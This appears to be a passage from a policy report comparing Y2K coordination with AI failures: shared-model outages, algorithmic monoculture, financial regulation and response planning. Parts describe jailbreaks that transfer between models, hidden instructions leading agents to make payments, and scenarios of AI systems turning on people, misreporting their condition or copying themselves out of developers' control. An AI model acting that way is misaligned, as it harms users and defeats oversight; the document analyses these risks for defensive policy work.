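An opponent can choose when a failure will do the most damage. Suppose that a failure of hospital software costs $1 million on an ordinary day and $20 million on the one day in a hundred when the hospitals are already overwhelmed. A fault that appears at random costs $1.19 million on average (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20). An attacker who can wait for the bad day causes a loss of $20 million, about 17 times as much. Similarly, in Christiano's scenario, the AI systems turn on people when they are least able to recover. The Y2K rollover, by contrast, fell on a Saturday that was also a public holiday, and its date had been known for decades.

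Publishing a fix for a security hole also shows opponents where the hole is, which puts anyone who has not yet closed it at greater risk. CERT/CC noted in 1999 that people were already publicising weaknesses on the internet, along with tools for exploiting them. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on a Qwen model and none on a closed-source model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones, and gave the full collection to British and American government institutes.

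This caution can make repairs harder for small developers. Before 2000, latecomers could buy cheap tools that others had paid to develop. A small developer outside the contest can ask the organisers to test its model against the whole collection, but it will not see the attacks, so it may learn that its model has a problem without learning exactly what to repair.

The work also does not end. Attackers who adapted their methods have easily got past defences whose designers had reported no successful attacks. The contest's organisers plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date.

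Some repairs can keep working even when attackers invent new methods. If the software around an agent gives it no way to make payments, no hidden instruction can cause it to make one. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, along with keeping outside material away from the part of a system that decides what to do. Both measures make the system less useful to its owner. The National Academies study describes the same trade-off in the Air Force, where blocking infected email attachments could leave a commander without the list of cargo on an aircraft.

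### What defenders gain

AI also helps the people doing the repairs. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, Stanford researchers and the company that ran the contest found in December 2025 that purpose-built AI agents could outperform most human professionals at penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and cost much less. Attackers can use such tools too, but the owner can use them first, before a product is on sale.

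Similar tools might even help the defender. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and an attacker's AI can find ten of them. If the defender uses an unrelated tool to find and repair 18, the attacker will be able to find, on average, one of the remaining two. If the defender instead uses the same model as the attacker, and finds and repairs the same ten, the attacker will find nothing, even though ten flaws remain. In practice, two searches with the same model will differ somewhat, and the defender still has to get the repairs installed everywhere before the attacker looks.

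The fact that attacks carry over between models may also be useful for defense. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether a small model can help protect a large one. A company might try each request on the small model and block it if the answer was harmful. In one example, a jailbreak made for a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million. The method needs attacks to carry over from strong models to weak ones, the direction in which they carry over best. An attacker who knew about the method would look for attacks that work on the large model but not on the small one.

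Models have become harder to attack. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Defenders can therefore make progress against an opponent, but 16% is still far too high for an agent that handles payments, and the attackers had not yet had a chance to work on the new model.

### How far each kind of failure resembles Y2K

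Most shared errors have no opponent trying to exploit them, so developers can publish them freely, and a correction lasts until the next retraining. That changes if someone can profit from the error. If five banks' models all accept the same kind of false document, a fraudster who finds out can use it against all five.

Shared-model failure resembles Y2K when the cause is a broken server or a bad update. But a provider that serves thousands of companies is also an attractive target, and attackers could use poisoned data to put a trigger into a model that all of those companies use. A customer's backup plan works against both accidents and attacks if the backup does not have the same weakness.

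The comparison with Y2K fails for vulnerabilities that AI models share. The harm comes from an attacker, attacks on the strongest models often work on the others, and a list of weaknesses helps attackers as well as defenders. Developers can reduce the number of successful attacks, and fixed limits on what agents may do will hold, but nobody can declare the job finished as the Cooperation Center did in 2000.

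Barriers between systems can stop a cascade whether it begins with an accident or an attack. Christiano described the hard case, in which some of the systems passing the failure along would also be working against the people trying to stop it. There is still little evidence that this will happen, and the objections to his account are reasonable. If it did happen, very little of the Y2K approach would apply, because the owners could no longer trust the systems they were repairing to report their own condition.

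## Who could make the repair and who bore the loss

The fifth feature of Y2K was that most owners could repair or replace their own systems and stood to lose if they did not. Auditors, card companies and lawyers put more pressure on owners who were slow to act.

### Letters, fines and lawsuits

According to Thomas, most audit firms had written to their clients by 1997 to ask for certification that every business-critical system would work through the rollover. Auditors approve a company's accounts partly on the assumption that it will stay in business, and they warned that they could not assume this about a company whose systems might fail. Companies rushed to get assurances from suppliers and to correct or replace equipment. The letters turned the date fault from a computing matter into one for the board, and Thomas lists changes to audit standards and regulation among the things that reliably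 get a board's attention.

Visa, a consortium of 20,000 banks, fined a bank each month until it corrected the fault. An executive said that Visa wanted to protect the card's brand name, which a faulty terminal damaged no matter which bank had supplied it. A report that Thomas quotes puts the fines at £600 to £100,000 a month, depending on a bank's volume of business, but Thomas himself gives a maximum of £10,000, so the top rate is uncertain.

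Owners also feared lawsuits. When card terminals supplied by HSBC failed in December 1999, retailers reportedly threatened a class action against the bank. For *Comparing Y2K and Climate Change*, Harihareswara (2019) spent a few hours reading research on why organisations acted. She found that regulators, the media, industry groups, experts on legal liability, and auditors, whose work insurers often required, had all contributed. People inside a company also had to believe that the computing department was not exaggerating to gain influence. She doubted that public panic alone had led anyone to act.

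### Owners who could not repair, or did not pay

Some owners depended on other people to make the repair. Many had lost track of their source code, and factory controllers usually ran their makers' own operating systems, often with undocumented programs on top. These owners could still replace their systems, but replacement also carried risks. Thomas describes an Australian utility that could no longer bill its customers accurately or collect their payments after a badly managed replacement. It ran out of money, the state government rescued it, and its directors lost their posts.

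Sometimes the loss fell on people who had no control over the system. When software in British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, the women who received wrong screening results bore the harm.

### Renting the part that fails

A company that uses an AI provider's model over the internet cannot inspect the model's internals, repair it or keep an old copy. If the company instead runs a downloaded copy of an openly available model, nobody else can change that copy overnight, and the company can retrain it. But the company still cannot search the model for a fault.

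Reed and colleagues argue that regulation assumes a firm knows the risks of its own activities and can control them, and that AI separates the firm from that knowledge and control. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, and customers may never learn of the limitations, which suppliers may keep confidential. Some risks also appear only when several companies' products run together. Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated firm primarily responsible, but would give developers a share of responsibility that matches what they know and control.

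This arrangement has become common in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) received responses from 196 firms for their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those the firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of firms' relationships with such suppliers.

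Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times. The figures are self-reported, and about 100 firms answered the full questionnaire. Companies also collected suppliers' assurances in 1997, but the careful ones could then test the systems by setting the clock forward.

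### The outage of June 2025

At 11.36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's cloud servers off from the network. These servers held the chips that run its models, so the company had less capacity. OpenAI reported that errors peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT users and 25% for customers of its API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products. The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, which was 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London.

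The AI Track's *ChatGPT and Sora suffer 10‑hour global outage* counted failures in 21 parts of ChatGPT, 14 parts of the API and four parts of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI's engineers stopped the automatic updates, then reinstalled the software on the affected servers. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) reproduces status updates showing that nearly all of ChatGPT had recovered about three hours after the API fully recovered, and that voice mode was still producing more errors than usual after that.

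Only OpenAI could repair the servers, so customers could do very little. They could retry failed requests. If 35% of requests failed independently, three attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.35^3), but repeated requests add to the load on the remaining servers. They could also try another OpenAI model, since o3 and 4o-mini worked intermittently while GPT-4o was mostly unusable. A company that had already connected its product to another provider could switch, but other customers had to wait.

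OpenAI had good reasons to hurry, since it was losing business and goodwill. But a provider deciding how cautiously to roll out an update will naturally think first of its own losses, which may be much smaller than its customers' combined losses. In contrast, a company updating its own payroll system in 1999 would itself have borne most of the loss from a failure.

### Why every firm may choose the same algorithm

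Customers won't necessarily spread themselves across different models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms acting sensibly may all choose the same model and end up worse off, even if it never breaks down.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each applicant has a true value that neither firm can see. A firm can rank the applicants by its own judgement, which is independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking if they both use it. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top applicant on its list, and the second takes the top remaining applicant on its own list. Applicants accept any offer they get.

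The result needs two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first applicant on either list must be better, on average, than the second applicant on the same list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good applicant behind.

Suppose that the algorithm is only as accurate as a person. If both firms use it, the second to hire gets the second name on the shared list. By the first condition, it would do better with a fresh list of its own, so a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own judgement. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, that preference weakens until the firm is indifferent. Write V(A,A) for a firm's average result when both use the algorithm, V(H,A) when it uses human judgement and its rival uses the algorithm,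 and V(H,H) when both use human judgement. At the point of indifference,

V(A,A) = V(H,A) < V(H,H).

The inequality follows from the second condition. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever its rival does, but both would still be better off if neither used it.

An example with invented figures shows the size of the effect. Suppose three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard one in which each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for a person and 0.46 for the algorithm. A person then ranks the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the applicant a firm hires.

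| The firm uses | Its rival uses its own judgement | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 each instead of 6.21. The loss is less than half a percent, and it would disappear if the algorithm put the best applicant first 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such a loss can occur, but they did not prove that it is large or that it happens with every algorithm.

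Two later papers suggest that the harm from sharing an algorithm is usually small. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that letting firms choose freely whether to share a technology can do only modest harm, and that a shared model may be at least as accurate as varied ones, for instance if it averages the estimates the firms would have made separately. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk there, but does not settle the question for other markets. These results concern the quality of hiring and do not include the extra damage when many firms fail at once, such as several banks being unable to make payments on the same day.

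### Ten firms and one model

The next example, also with invented figures, adds that damage. Each day, ten firms face the same decision. They can all use one model that is wrong on 1% of days, or ten different models that are each wrong on 1.2% of days, independently of each other. A wrong decision costs the firm $1,000. If five or more firms are wrong on the same day, other people lose a further $1 million.

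| | One shared model | Ten varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Average daily loss per firm | $10 | $12 |
| Chance that five or more are wrong on a given day | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 17 million |
| Average daily loss to other people | $10,000 | about 6 cents |

Each firm saves $2 a day with the shared model, so each picks it. Together they save $20 a day and cost everyone else $10,000. Any extra loss above $2,000 would outweigh the saving.

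Making the firms pay for the extra damage might not change which model they use. If each paid a tenth of it, a firm that switched models alone would still pay, because the other nine would go on failing together. Six firms would have to switch before failures of five or more firms at once became much rarer. A charge of more than $2 a day for using the most common model would work better, because it would give each firm a reason to switch whatever the others did. Visa's fines worked this way.

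The varied models in the example are unrealistically independent. If a tenth of their failures had a common cause, all ten would fail together on about 0.12% of days, and the average loss to other people would be $1,200 a day, still only about an eighth of the loss with one shared model.

### Can firms buy variety?

Using different models protects firms only if those models fail at different times, but more capable models from different makers tend to make similar mistakes. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) found that whether several accurate models trained on the same data can avoid failing on the same person depends on where the mistake comes from.

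Some mistakes come from gaps in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a qualified applicant with an unusual career, and the training data contains 1,000 random records. The chance that the data includes no such applicant is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it includes none, every model trained on that data may reject these applicants, no matter how many firms train one. Reducing the chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid needing extra data in this way.

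Other mistakes come from chance in the training itself, such as the random numbers a model starts with. Retraining on the same data can then help. Suppose that the answer for a given person depends mostly on the random start and rarely on which records happened to be in the data. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about that person, and ρ is the chance that a different sample of records would change the answer, the chance that k retrained models are all wrong is at most

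(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five models, this is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, compared with 10% for a single model. The guarantee holds for at least 90% of the samples the firms might have drawn. Training methods this stable need far more data, so Cohen and colleagues generally recommend training each model on a separate portion of the data. Even with the same total amount of data, two weaker models trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one stronger model used twice.

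A group of banks could follow this advice for credit models they train themselves, but not for a foundation model, which would cost them far too much to train. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions. Most products built on foundation models share a pretrained component, a case the researchers leave for future work.

Companies can more easily buy from two providers, but both may rely on the same equipment. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", whom its statement did not name. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. But a company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have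 had trouble with both that morning, and it had no way to check beforehand whether the two services shared a building.

### What financial regulators are doing

British regulators now oversee some suppliers directly. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system. In July 2026 it designated the first four, the cloud units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added five more on 17 November: BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, a payments company that runs its services on several clouds. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine. Regulators oversee only the specific services that the financial system relies on, and the government expects to designate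 few companies.

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, explained the rules in International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* by saying that when the same providers serve thousands of firms, one failure can "reverberate across the financial system". The regulators have not decided who will pay for the oversight. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they are taking comments on this until 19 January 2027.

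Banks and insurers remain responsible for their own suppliers. They must identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible conditions. The European Union has had similar rules, along with oversight of critical technology suppliers, since January 2025. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that measuring disruption by its length can miss a failing model. If a lender's model gradually gets worse at judging a new group of customers, it still answers every application on time, so the lender records no disruption. Shelby suggests that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become to count as having failed, and plan how to continue without it.

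Members of Parliament have accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026) rejected this for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand disruption. It is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities coordinate their response to several cyber incidents at once.

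These rules resemble the auditors' letters of 1997, but a bank subject to them now can often only arrange a backup. Designating the supplier puts pressure on the company that can make the repair, but the government has not yet designated any company that specialises in AI models.

### Who can repair each kind of failure

Shared-model failure only partly has this feature. The model's provider can make the repair and loses business while its service is down, but its customers bear much of the loss and can do little more than keep a backup.

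No one is responsible for fixing the errors that AI models share. A firm sees only its own mistakes, and no developer can be sure that its model's mistakes differ from those of other models. The loss often falls on someone outside the firm, such as an applicant whom every employer rejects.

When AI models share a vulnerability, developers can make their own models harder to attack, but customers cannot. Customers can limit what an agent has permission to do, and a bank whose agent could send money to a thief has a strong reason to set such limits. As before 2000, those who can make this part of the repair also bear much of the loss.

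A cascade within one company closely resembles the Y2K case, because the company can correct its own connections and bears the loss if it does not. When a cascade spreads between companies, the company that starts it may lose little while those further along lose a great deal. The most exposed companies would have to persuade others to make the repair, or pay them to do it.

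## How much Y2K coordination relied on these features

Before 2000, governments and industry groups did much of this persuading. They made agencies report their progress, shared repair methods between companies and got competitors to talk to each other. Anyone who wants to do the same for AI needs to know which parts of this work depended on the five features of Y2K, and how much the work achieved, which people still disagree about.

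### The coordinators

A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB, in charge of it. Koskinen asked each department to send someone who could make decisions on the spot, as he described during the COVID-19 pandemic in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. Independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve usually keep their distance from White House projects, but all of them agreed to join.

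The Council spent an afternoon listing 25 areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause the country serious trouble, including water treatment and chemical companies. Koskinen asked the national trade associations in each area to run a working group with a federal agency. Many answered that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but never organised operations. GAO reports that more than 250 organisations eventually took part. The Senate Special Committee thought there was too little time to regulate from the top down, except in industries such as finance that already had strong regulators.

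Koskinen visited the United Nations in the spring of 1998 and found by summer that it would not take on Y2K by itself. With the help of Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, he invited UN members to a meeting that December. He hoped for about 30 countries, and by his count 100 came. He later told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had started a serious national effort.

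Between the two meetings, the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened with World Bank funding and the UN's endorsement. It had no power to give orders, but according to its own report, its staff sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days and helped organise 45 regional conferences. Late in 1999, people working on Y2K began "pushing on any open door", meaning they asked an institution for help once and went elsewhere if it showed little interest.

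### What each part needed

| Part of the coordination | What it did | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress reports and report cards | Showed which agencies were behind | A fixed date, and a countable measure of completion that testers could check |
| Shared tools, guides and standards | Saved owners from each working out the repair alone | One known cause, so that a method that worked for one owner worked for others |
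| Open exchange of readiness information, with legal protection from 1998 | Told owners which products were faulty and how others had repaired them | No opponent who could use the information |
| President's Council, sector groups and Cooperation Center | Brought together people who could not give each other orders | Willing members, who joined because each had systems to repair and something to lose |
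| Contingency plans | Kept services running when a repair failed | None of the five, though the date told managers which night to have extra staff on duty |
| Supply-chain maps | Showed whose failure could stop whose work | None of the five, though an opponent could use a map too |
| One senior official in charge | Gave agencies and industries one person to deal with | None of the five, though the date helped that person get attention |

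Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee, graded the agencies on their progress. The Department of Energy said the report cards got the attention of its senior managers. The Office of Management and Budget's reports served a similar purpose. Its *11th Quarterly Report* (1999), dated 14 December, covered small and independent agencies as well as the large departments.

Agencies and companies mostly reported on themselves, which the Senate Special Committee compared in February 1999 to letting students grade their own tests. But the Cooperation Center found that national coordinators almost always predicted the outcome in their own countries more accurately than outsiders did, and tended to be too cautious. The Center attributed this to the coordinators knowing that people would hold them to account for the results. The fixed date created that pressure, because a coordinator who exaggerated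 in November would have been found out in January. A company that exaggerates its readiness for an AI failure may go years without anyone noticing.

Koskinen used the deadline in a similar way when he persuaded industries to publish their progress every quarter from January 1999. The oil and gas companies feared that admitting they were only 40% finished would cause panic. He told them that the admission would make people believe them when they later reported that they had finished. For AI, a regulator could set a date and count how many hospitals had rehearsed losing their AI provider by then. It could not count the errors that AI models still share, because nobody has a list of them.

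Shared tools and information saved the most work where many owners had the same product. The Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran a public list of medical equipment and its Y2K status. The list received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999. A hospital could look up its model of heart monitor there instead of testing each monitor.

### A law to let companies talk

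Soon after Koskinen started, people from the finance and telecommunications industries told him that their lawyers had forbidden them to exchange Y2K information with competitors. The lawyers feared prosecution for collusion under the antitrust laws, and lawsuits if anything a company said about a product turned out to be wrong. Koskinen decided that Congress had no time for its usual hearings and debates, so a bill to address these fears would need unanimous consent in both houses. Trial lawyers generally oppose limits on liability, and a single objection could have stopped the bill, but nobody objected when the clerk of the House read out its title.

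The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act became law in October 1998. It limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith and eased worries about antitrust law. GAO reports that several large telephone companies then offered to share information with smaller ones, and that leaders of the electricity industry began regional conferences on faulty chips, testing and backup plans. But four months after the law passed, the Senate committee still found that most companies disclosed very little because they feared lawsuits and losing a competitive advantage.

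Congress could pass a similar law for AI companies. It would help with accidental failures, such as a bad update, but less with weaknesses that attackers can use, because an industry that reports closing 40% of its security holes also tells attackers that 60% are still open.

### Why people joined, and what would have worked anyway

The Cooperation Center gives two main reasons why so many countries took part. Y2K threatened all of them, and a country that repaired its own systems could still suffer if a neighbour it depended on did not. Industries reasoned the same way. Banks assessed the readiness of telephone companies, and telephone companies assessed power companies. Publishing these assessments made it harder for any industry to consider only its own readiness.

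Koskinen also relied on embarrassment. He and the National Governors Association invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting. Any state without a coordinator would quickly appoint one, because no governor wanted to be the only one without a plan. The same tactic could work for any problem that governors accept as their responsibility. Such a meeting would be harder to hold about errors that AI models share, since no developer or customer is clearly responsible for them.

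Having one senior official helped in a way that required little technical knowledge. Koskinen told governors, mayors and company presidents that they only had to ask at every senior meeting how their organisation was doing on Y2K. Their staff would then want some progress to report.

Contingency plans and maps of suppliers are also useful against storms, strikes and cyberattacks. Only their staffing was specific to Y2K. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had about 800 employees on duty for the rollover, and for the first time the emergency managers of all 50 states were on duty at the same time for the same hazard. No government can keep that up every night for an AI failure that might come at any time.

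### Countries and firms that did little

The Australian economist John Quiggin has made the fullest case that most of the effort was unnecessary. He had said so in a newspaper before the rollover (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*). He favoured "fix on failure", meaning repairing systems when they went wrong, for all but the few that had to run continuously.

Italy is Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the head of that body estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing much went wrong in any of them. His other example is small American firms. Early in 1999 the Senate committee cited a survey in which more than 40% of 14 million small businesses planned to do nothing,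 yet few reported trouble afterwards. The President's Council explained that companies often repaired Y2K errors before anyone outside noticed. Quiggin concluded that fix on failure had worked.

He also argued that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. The Gartner Group had forecast that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if three failures had been expected in 1999, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. Owners also had reasons to keep failures quiet, and they had already repaired many critical systems by 1999. His argument is stronger against the last few months of spending than against the whole effort.

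Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit for the savings and a great deal of blame if a system failed, while one who repaired everything could cite the quiet rollover as proof that the money was well spent. The risk of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, and he thought it helped explain why only English-speaking countries had responded on a large scale.

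### Replies to the critics

Some countries that seemed to have done little about Y2K had done a lot. Critics often cited £1.6 million as the Italian government's spending on the problem. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* reports Gartner's reply that this covered only the coordination office's running costs and left out billions spent by government departments and businesses.

Late starters also benefited from work that others had paid for. By 1999 they could buy cheap repair tools and corrected versions of products. Early testers had found that serious trouble arose in only a few situations, so latecomers knew where to look. Multinational companies repaired their own plants abroad and helped the firms around them. According to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget included help for its Asian suppliers and overtime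 for staff supporting paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

Quiggin had two answers to the claim that Italy had relied on Y2K work done in the United States. First, Italy could not have done so if owners had to check vast numbers of individual devices. Second, if Italy could rely on American work, Australia should have waited and done the same. The first answer overlooks how much of the work was the same everywhere, since a supplier that corrected a program for American customers could send the correction to Italian ones. The second is good advice for one country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the tools.

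Another reply is that less computerised countries had less to repair. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy. He added that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because old programs were the most likely to use two-digit years.

The Cooperation Center tried to settle the matter by dividing each country's Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for its number of computer systems. Thomas reproduces three of the results.

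| Country | Estimated Y2K spending | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent half as much as the United States on this measure. Across 50 countries, the figure ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. The Center concluded that countries differed less than critics thought, and that those more dependent on computers spent proportionately more.

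The measure has serious weaknesses. Telephones are a poor guide to how many computers a country had and don't indicate their age. The Center said it had little reliable data on the number of computer systems and no good data on how much countries depended on them. It used telephones per person to measure that dependence, so telephones appear on both sides of the comparison. The spending figures seem to cover only 1999, by which time countries that started early had already done much of the work. International Data Corporation, which supplied the figures, put total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 a line. If Italy spent nearly all its money in 1999, the real gap between the two countries was about eightfold. The index also doesn't measure how many failures the spending prevented.

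The list does count against one of Quiggin's arguments. Sweden, which tops it, is not an English-speaking country, and the Senate committee notes that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Fear of lawsuits can therefore be only part of the reason for heavy spending.

The Senate committee judged the American effort justified but still found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". It reported that most repairs outside the United States consisted of setting clocks back to an earlier year. This was a temporary fix, but it suggests that many systems could work with the wrong date.

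### Doubts inside the US Air Force

Some people who did the repairs agreed with the critics. "I think we spent a lot more than was necessary," one member of the Air Force's software staff told the National Academies. Another said there was a genuine risk but that publicity and plentiful money had led people to overstate it. A third said he had wasted ten months of his life.

Air Force staff estimated that the programme had changed up to half of the computer equipment and software on their lists, but only 2% to 5% of other items such as generators and alarms. Most of the apparent waste was therefore in checking equipment that rarely contained the fault. Similarly, the Senate committee reports that forecasts in late 1998 and early 1999 were that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested about one in 100,000.

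The coordination caused some of this waste. Because headquarters wanted every figure to reach 100%, staff wrote reports twice a week on unfinished items, most of them in the lowest category of importance. One officer spent days answering questions about systems whose users said they would just use pencil and paper if they failed. Fear of lawsuits added to the waste, although under a 1999 law organisations had to show only a reasonable effort to prevent Y2K failures. The measures that sped up slow agencies also led careful ones to check items as minor as refrigerators.

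These staff were used to software that failed and could be repaired, so they may have underestimated what a failure would have meant to a commander. But they knew their systems well, and they complained mostly about equipment that mattered little. Quiggin later took a similar position on that point. In *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the rollover, he agreed that large organisations had needed to repair critical systems that relied on correct dates. He had served on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no such systems, yet it was advised to check its microwave ovens.

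### How much a quiet rollover proves

Nobody can test what would have happened in 1999 without the coordination, and Quiggin complains that no government published a proper comparison of costs and benefits. The debate was still going on when Mussington (2002) studied it for the research organisation RAND in *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

The more forgiving the Y2K problem was, the less we can learn from its quiet outcome about whether coordination works. Suppose, for illustration, that effective coordination gives a 95% chance of a quiet rollover. If the chance would have been 10% without it, a quiet rollover multiplies the odds that coordination works by 9.5 (0.95 ÷ 0.10). If the chance would have been 80%, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.2.

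The evidence suggests that Y2K left room for late repairs in most places but was dangerous in a few. The Swedish reactor and the card terminals failed when they processed a date in 2000, and large organisations could not have repaired millions of lines of code in the first week of January. Shared tools made their repairs much cheaper. But most small firms could wait, as could the owners of most devices with embedded chips. Coordination therefore probably saved a lot of money and prevented some serious failures, but it's doubtful that it saved the world from collapse.

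Coordination may also have prevented panic, which fixing systems only after they failed would not have done. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that Australia's Treasury saw a loss of business and consumer confidence as the greatest immediate threat. Koskinen attended 23 public meetings at which local banks, utilities and emergency managers described their progress. Some people stockpiled, and at least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, but there was no general panic. Earlier warnings about Y2K had caused some of the fear.

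Copying this coordination would therefore probably help less with a harder problem than the usual account of Y2K implies. Fix on failure worked for small firms because a wrong date on an invoice was easy to see, did little damage and was quick to correct. An outage at an AI provider is just as easy to see, but customers have to wait for someone else to correct it. When several employers' models wrongly reject the same applicant, none of the employers is likely to notice, so nobody fixes the error.

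### Preparing to respond

Leading AI developers publish safety policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply if they find them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) assumes that some failures will happen and argues that these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if it failed. Each company has its own triggers for action, but none knows what the others would do. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself, and everyone is unsure how serious the situation is.

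Mengesha argues that the neglect arises because a company that slows its work or keeps staff on standby bears the cost, while the benefit spreads across society. Y2K had less of this problem, because a company that repaired its payroll system got most of the benefit itself.

The paper proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible emergencies, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. It could restrict who saw them, which would reduce some of the risk from opponents. Mengesha writes that the registry needs at least a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

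Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity and does not discuss Y2K. But the registry consists largely of contingency plans and maps of who depends on whom, the parts of Y2K coordination that needed the fewest special features. The hard part is finding willing members. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know how much they needed, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. In 1999, by contrast, everyone knew what they had to finish and by when.

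The registry is meant to make up for this by letting members see what others plan to do. Mengesha also suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to publicly owned computing power, and a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. He concedes that companies might file plans they could not or did not intend to carry out. Regular exercises would expose some of these, just as they would have exposed the problem at the Air Force bases that could not find their backup plans.

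If Quiggin is right about Y2K, Mengesha's case is stronger in one respect. Fix on failure worked because firms had people who could respond quickly, and Quiggin himself wanted more of the Y2K money spent on general disaster preparation. Mengesha still expects prevention to matter most for the gravest risks. Small firms could wait to see what Y2K did to them, but Mengesha suggests that AI failures may be too fast and too severe for anyone to learn that way.

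## Two attempts to reuse the Y2K approach, 1998–2003 and 2026

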